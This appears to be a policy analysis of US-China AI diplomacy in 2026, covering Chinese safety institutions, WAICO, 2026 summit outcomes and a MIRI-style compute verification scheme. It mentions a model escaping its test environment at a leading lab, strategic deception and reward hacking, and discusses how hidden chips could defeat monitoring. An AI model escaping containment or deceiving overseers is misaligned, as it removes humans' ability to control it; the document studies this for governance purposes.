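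There are signs that Chinese institutions are paying more attention to loss of control. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on AI agents from the standards body, which is mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks but also proposes limits on autonomy and ways to intervene. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the AI regulator had itself flagged loss of control.

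According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. A government that took this view would resemble the one in the worked example that puts the risk at 2% and races whatever its rival does.

### An AI organisation in Shanghai

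Beijing has put more visible effort into a new institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Malaysia and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, while WAICO was still settling its leadership, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

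The founding agreement commits WAICO to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. The most concrete offer so far is Xi's promise of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Many governments want this kind of help. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before a UN meeting on AI that month, governments were the only group to rank building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

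China also benefits. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a strategy of courting the Global South to help set international AI rules, backed by cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI released a powerful open-weight model, Kimi K3, during the Shanghai conference. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that such models give Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, and that WAICO is a way to encourage them to do so. She wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that the organisation is gaining traction.

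WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing and China still calls the UN the main channel for governing AI. It might one day spread safety standards among countries that use Chinese models. But while the United States stays out, WAICO cannot give either the US or Chinese government any assurance about the other country's frontier projects.

### Does Beijing want safety or chips?

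Some American hawks suspect that Beijing talks about safety to get looser chip controls, and they can find support in Chinese sources. In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three Fudan University researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. Asia Society's account of the 2026 conference includes the argument that limits on compute make AI less safe because they leave laboratories with less compute for testing. The argument has some merit, since testing does use compute, but laboratories could use extra chips for other purposes.

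The suspicion explains China's actions at home less well. CAICT's benchmark and the successive frameworks are addressed to Chinese developers, which makes them an unlikely way to lobby Washington. Beijing has also been cautious about the chips it could get. The Fudan researchers report that after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, China balked at the conditions, which included giving the US government a share of the revenue and testing the chips on American soil. No H200s from those approvals had arrived by late May 2026. Beijing clearly wants the export controls lifted and uses talks on AI to press for that, but it could still worry about losing control of AI.

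Chinese officials and commentators distrust American motives in turn. Beijing has accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). When Amodei called for pacing in September, the foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The essay did ask for both China's cooperation on safety and continued limits on its chips, much as Xi had paired human control with a complaint about national security. A Chinese reader can therefore doubt Amodei's motives for the same reason an American might doubt Xi's.

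### Chinese experts

Some of the clearest Chinese warnings come from people with access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told the Shanghai conference that AI that controls its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also made the scientists' argument against racing, that hurried deployment might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

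Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, and Andrew Yao both signed the IDAIS statement from Shanghai. The Fudan researchers see little chance of comprehensive cooperation soon, but think both countries have a national security interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals.

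Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues for a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and warning signs for dangers such as self-replication, strategic deception and AI research that runs out of control. The laboratory tested 18 leading models against them. Concordia AI, which also monitors frontier models itself, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated.

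Others distrust cooperation. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times (2026), predicted that the September talks would produce "toothless risk management clauses" and nothing on China's real concerns, access to technology and easier export controls. He thought Washington wanted global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, however, told a Beijing security forum the same month that the two countries should build up their dialogue because the need for cooperation was growing.

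It is hard to tell how much weight any of them carries. Scientists who sign joint statements with Westerners are the ones already interested in cooperation, and a columnist does not speak for the government either. Zheng's briefing at least shows that the leadership chose to hear from someone who takes loss of control seriously.

### What the companies promise and what they want

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models, and advance research on frontier safety. A July 2025 revision broadened the research promise to cover preventing frontier risks, but did not define those risks. It also added a commitment to take part in international dialogue. Five more companies joined, including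 the phone maker Vivo and the telecoms company ZTE.

CAICT and an industry alliance have since published summaries of 43 common practices for keeping the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies' practices. An outsider could not use them to judge whether DeepSeek, for example, would notice a model evading its controls.

More specific measures appeared in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, limits on using Kimi for offensive hacking, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its task is scored instead of doing the task. Companies have commercial reasons for all of these measures, but the measures are also relevant to keeping AI under control.

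The same companies openly say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, that it would keep its models open, and that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips rather than money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first aim, and later that year he described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Zhipu has tried to work with Western companies on safety. It signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and eight months later the US government put it on a trade blacklist.

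### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

A company's ambition to build AGI does not mean that the state has a crash programme to get there first. When Chinese leaders discuss the purpose of AI in public, they mostly talk about the economy. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, Xi (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, called for the "broad application of AI" and industrial upgrading. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets, including use of AI agents and smart devices by more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in its factories, range of industries and cost-conscious business owners.

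Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that deploying AI throughout a city could be a route to AGI, because the systems would learn from the physical world. If they are right, spreading AI through the economy is also partly a way to pursue AGI.

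Still, the public record suggests that China's government is trying to spread useful AI widely and have strong companies near the frontier, rather than staking everything on reaching AGI first. A secret AGI programme could exist without appearing in speeches or plans, but it would need a great deal of compute.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. In August 2026 Chatham House reported that China's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two of Anthropic's. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford's *AI Index*, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March. American companies have released stronger models since, and models that score similarly on one benchmark can differ more on long or difficult tasks.

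The gap in compute is much wider. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The Fudan researchers put American private investment in AI at roughly 23 times China's. They also report that China's chip industry is growing, and that Chinese AI accelerators made up more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025.

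If Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, it would give up fairly little by accepting limits on training the most advanced systems, and the United States would have less to fear from slowing down. Agreement on open models would be harder to reach, because nobody can take back a model once its developer has published it, and China's appeal to the Global South depends on publishing good ones.

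If China is racing to AGI, it is doing so from behind and with less compute than the United States. It would then have a strong reason to reject any cap that preserved the US lead, as Salib warned. The United States would also need good evidence that no large Chinese project was continuing in secret.

Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. To the extent this is true, slower American progress would slow the Chinese companies too. That would ease Amodei's fear that Chinese projects could pull ahead while American companies held back, but only until the Chinese models caught up with the American ones.

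## What have the two governments agreed, and could a larger deal be checked?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to alert each other to serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit anything either country builds. A limit would need far better checks than talks do, and some of the tools for those checks do not exist yet.

### Agreements before 2026

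Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 over the objections of some British politicians, including former prime minister Liz Truss. China signed the Bletchley Declaration there, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that unintended problems of control, among other causes, could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they took on no enforceable obligations.

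President Biden talked to China about AI while restricting its access to chips. He limited sales of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, about a month before he and Xi agreed in California to hold talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about the restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, later argued on Anthropic's behalf for the largest possible American lead.

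In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments made this public. The commitment rules out delegating that decision to AI, but it doesn't address an AI system taking control without authorization. Neither government offered a way to verify compliance.

In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and that July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is binding, and neither covers military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and has no power to inspect anyone. The Trump administration voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

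### The 2026 talks

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. The trip was the first visit by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Progress was slow at first, and in late July the Chinese foreign ministry was still promising to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026).

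The two governments held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent's direct access to Trump helps, but having trade negotiators handle AI safety also makes it easier to bargain away for concessions on tariffs or chips.

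At the Washington summit, the two leaders endorsed the dialogue and agreed to set up the channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) summarises the American one. The two versions match on substance, but the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement. An "SI incident" in the American text therefore presumably means any serious AI incident, even if the system involved is not far more capable than people.

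Berkowitz pointed out that neither government has explained what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. Washington would probably have had nothing to report about the Hugging Face intrusion if the threshold were damage in the other country. But if the threshold were a model escaping from its test environment, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about an embarrassing failure at a leading American company, and could have done so quickly only if OpenAI had reported the escape promptly.

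Trump showed little interest in going further. During the summit, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) interpreted the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful, since loss of control is one of the things developers test for. But neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit nine days later nor the report of Bessent's interview afterwards mentions that the exchange took place.

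In between, on November 16, the United States tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) lists the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. Bessent's department was writing new restrictions on China in the same month that it was negotiating with China on AI safety.

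Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would cover far fewer decisions. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted closer coordination against AI safety risks, but its report did not mention military decisions. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is better evidence of agreement, because both governments published it.

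| Item | US and Chinese accounts | Does it address loss of control? | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both announced it | Possibly; the stated subject is "risks and benefits" | Agenda and aims |
| Incident channel | Both announced it | Yes, if an escape counts as an incident | Alert threshold, deadline, contents of an alert |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected it; not in China's September list | Partly, through tests before release | Which tests and which models |
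| Humans in military decisions | Bessent reported it; not in Xinhua's account | Only where people might hand decisions to AI | "Major" and "involved" |
| Military crisis memorandum | Both want to conclude one | Not directly | The text itself |

Nothing in the table is legally binding. The November chip rule is binding, but it is American law aimed at China. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The meeting or the end of the truce could change the terms of the AI talks, which depend heavily on the wider relationship.

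### What can the Cold War teach?

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made the best-known historical case for a larger deal in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2023). They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else, and that Washington and Beijing should start talking about AI before the danger fully arrives. In the longer term, they wanted an international body for AI comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

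Cold War history supports the view that rivals need not trust each other to accept limits. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers. Each could count the other's silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They did not agree to station inspectors outside each other's missile plants until their 1987 treaty.

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, but it let both sides put several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads kept growing. A limit on AI chips could fail in the same way if developers learned to build much more capable systems with the same number of chips.

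The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, is a less encouraging precedent. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Germs are easy to hide and laboratories have many innocent uses. Software is also easy to hide and has many innocent uses, and Kissinger and Allison acknowledged that AI is much harder to observe than missiles, which are physical and countable. AI hardware is more like missiles, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a large building, so most plans for verification start with chips.

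### How would verification work?

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would:

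- ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations
- allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring
- ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations
- require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility.

These limits are strict. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The MIRI limit is a hundredth of that figure. People could keep using existing models, but developers would have to stop training new frontier models.

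Inspectors would be looking for large clusters of chips, because these can reach 10²⁴ operations quickly. If each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, 1,000 chips would take about 29 days and a data centre with 100,000 chips would take about seven hours. Sixteen chips would need about five years, which explains why the draft exempts such small clusters.

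The last figure means that counting chips is not enough. A large data centre that serves ordinary users could break the limit overnight, or use 1% of its chips for a month. An inspector has to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Verification would therefore take five steps:

1. **Declare data centres.** Each government lists its facilities and the chips in them. The other compares the list with satellite images, electricity use and its own intelligence. This works well for a site with 100,000 chips, which needs well over 100 megawatts. A cluster of 1,000 needs only one or two, no more than many ordinary industrial buildings.
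2. **Track chips.** Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can count them as they leave and follow them by serial number to a declared site. China would have to open its own chip factories to this too.
3. **Inspect sites.** Inspectors count the chips, install cameras and seals, and return without much notice. They also need a right to visit places that nobody declared.
4. **Check what the chips compute.** Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The operator later hands over a record of the training, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of it to see whether they get the same snapshots.
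5. **Protect secrets.** No company will give its models to a rival government. Instead, the operator can give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot, which fixes its contents without revealing them. The inspectors then repeat the calculation on computers that both sides have examined, in a sealed room, and only the result of the comparison leaves the room.

The first three steps use existing tools, such as satellites, customs records and inspectors, although no country has applied them to AI on this scale. Data centres that must identify their users under the November chip rule have to keep records an inspector could check, and a treaty would need such records.

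The last two steps need much more development. In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually use these to check compliance, but warned that some of the technology had yet to be built or tested against a determined attacker.

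Monitoring features built into American chips also have a political problem. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied installing them. Neither government is likely to trust a monitoring system that the other designed alone. A separate device that both countries design and test for security flaws seems more promising.

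### What could defeat the checks?

Hidden chips are the most obvious difficulty. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reported that the US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and the criminal inquiry was still going on in November 2026. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The cluster in the example would need less than 1% of that number. A treaty that began with China declaring its chips would have to cover many that China does not officially have.

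A small hidden cluster might not matter much by itself. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would take about eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Verification can miss some chips as long as it can find every project large enough to change the balance of power. How reliable it must be also depends on how much risk each government sees, as the payoff example showed.

Small clusters become more dangerous as algorithms become more efficient. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models took to train. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If that continued, after about two and a half years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had taken 10²⁶ at the start, and a fixed limit would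 permit models as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

The MIRI draft deals with this by letting the parties lower the limits and by banning research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the plan. Chips have to be manufactured and powered, so they are easier to track than a better algorithm, which can fit in a short document. The draft relies partly on watching and interviewing researchers, and on whistleblowers among them. This could work while few people can do such research and they know what their colleagues are doing.

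Checking a deal would work much less well once AI does most of the research. A government could then run a secret project with few human witnesses, and the chips running its AI researchers would look much like chips used to answer customers' questions. Automating research also shortens the time between a violation and its consequences. But automated researchers need compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Controlling chips would therefore slow a secret programme, though for how long is very uncertain.

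In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for help with this problem. They wanted both technical and diplomatic tools for pacing automated AI development. Much of that work could begin without a treaty. For example, American and Chinese engineers could try to defeat the same monitoring device, or practise checking a harmless training run without seeing the model. Neither government would have to give up any chips to find out whether these methods worked.
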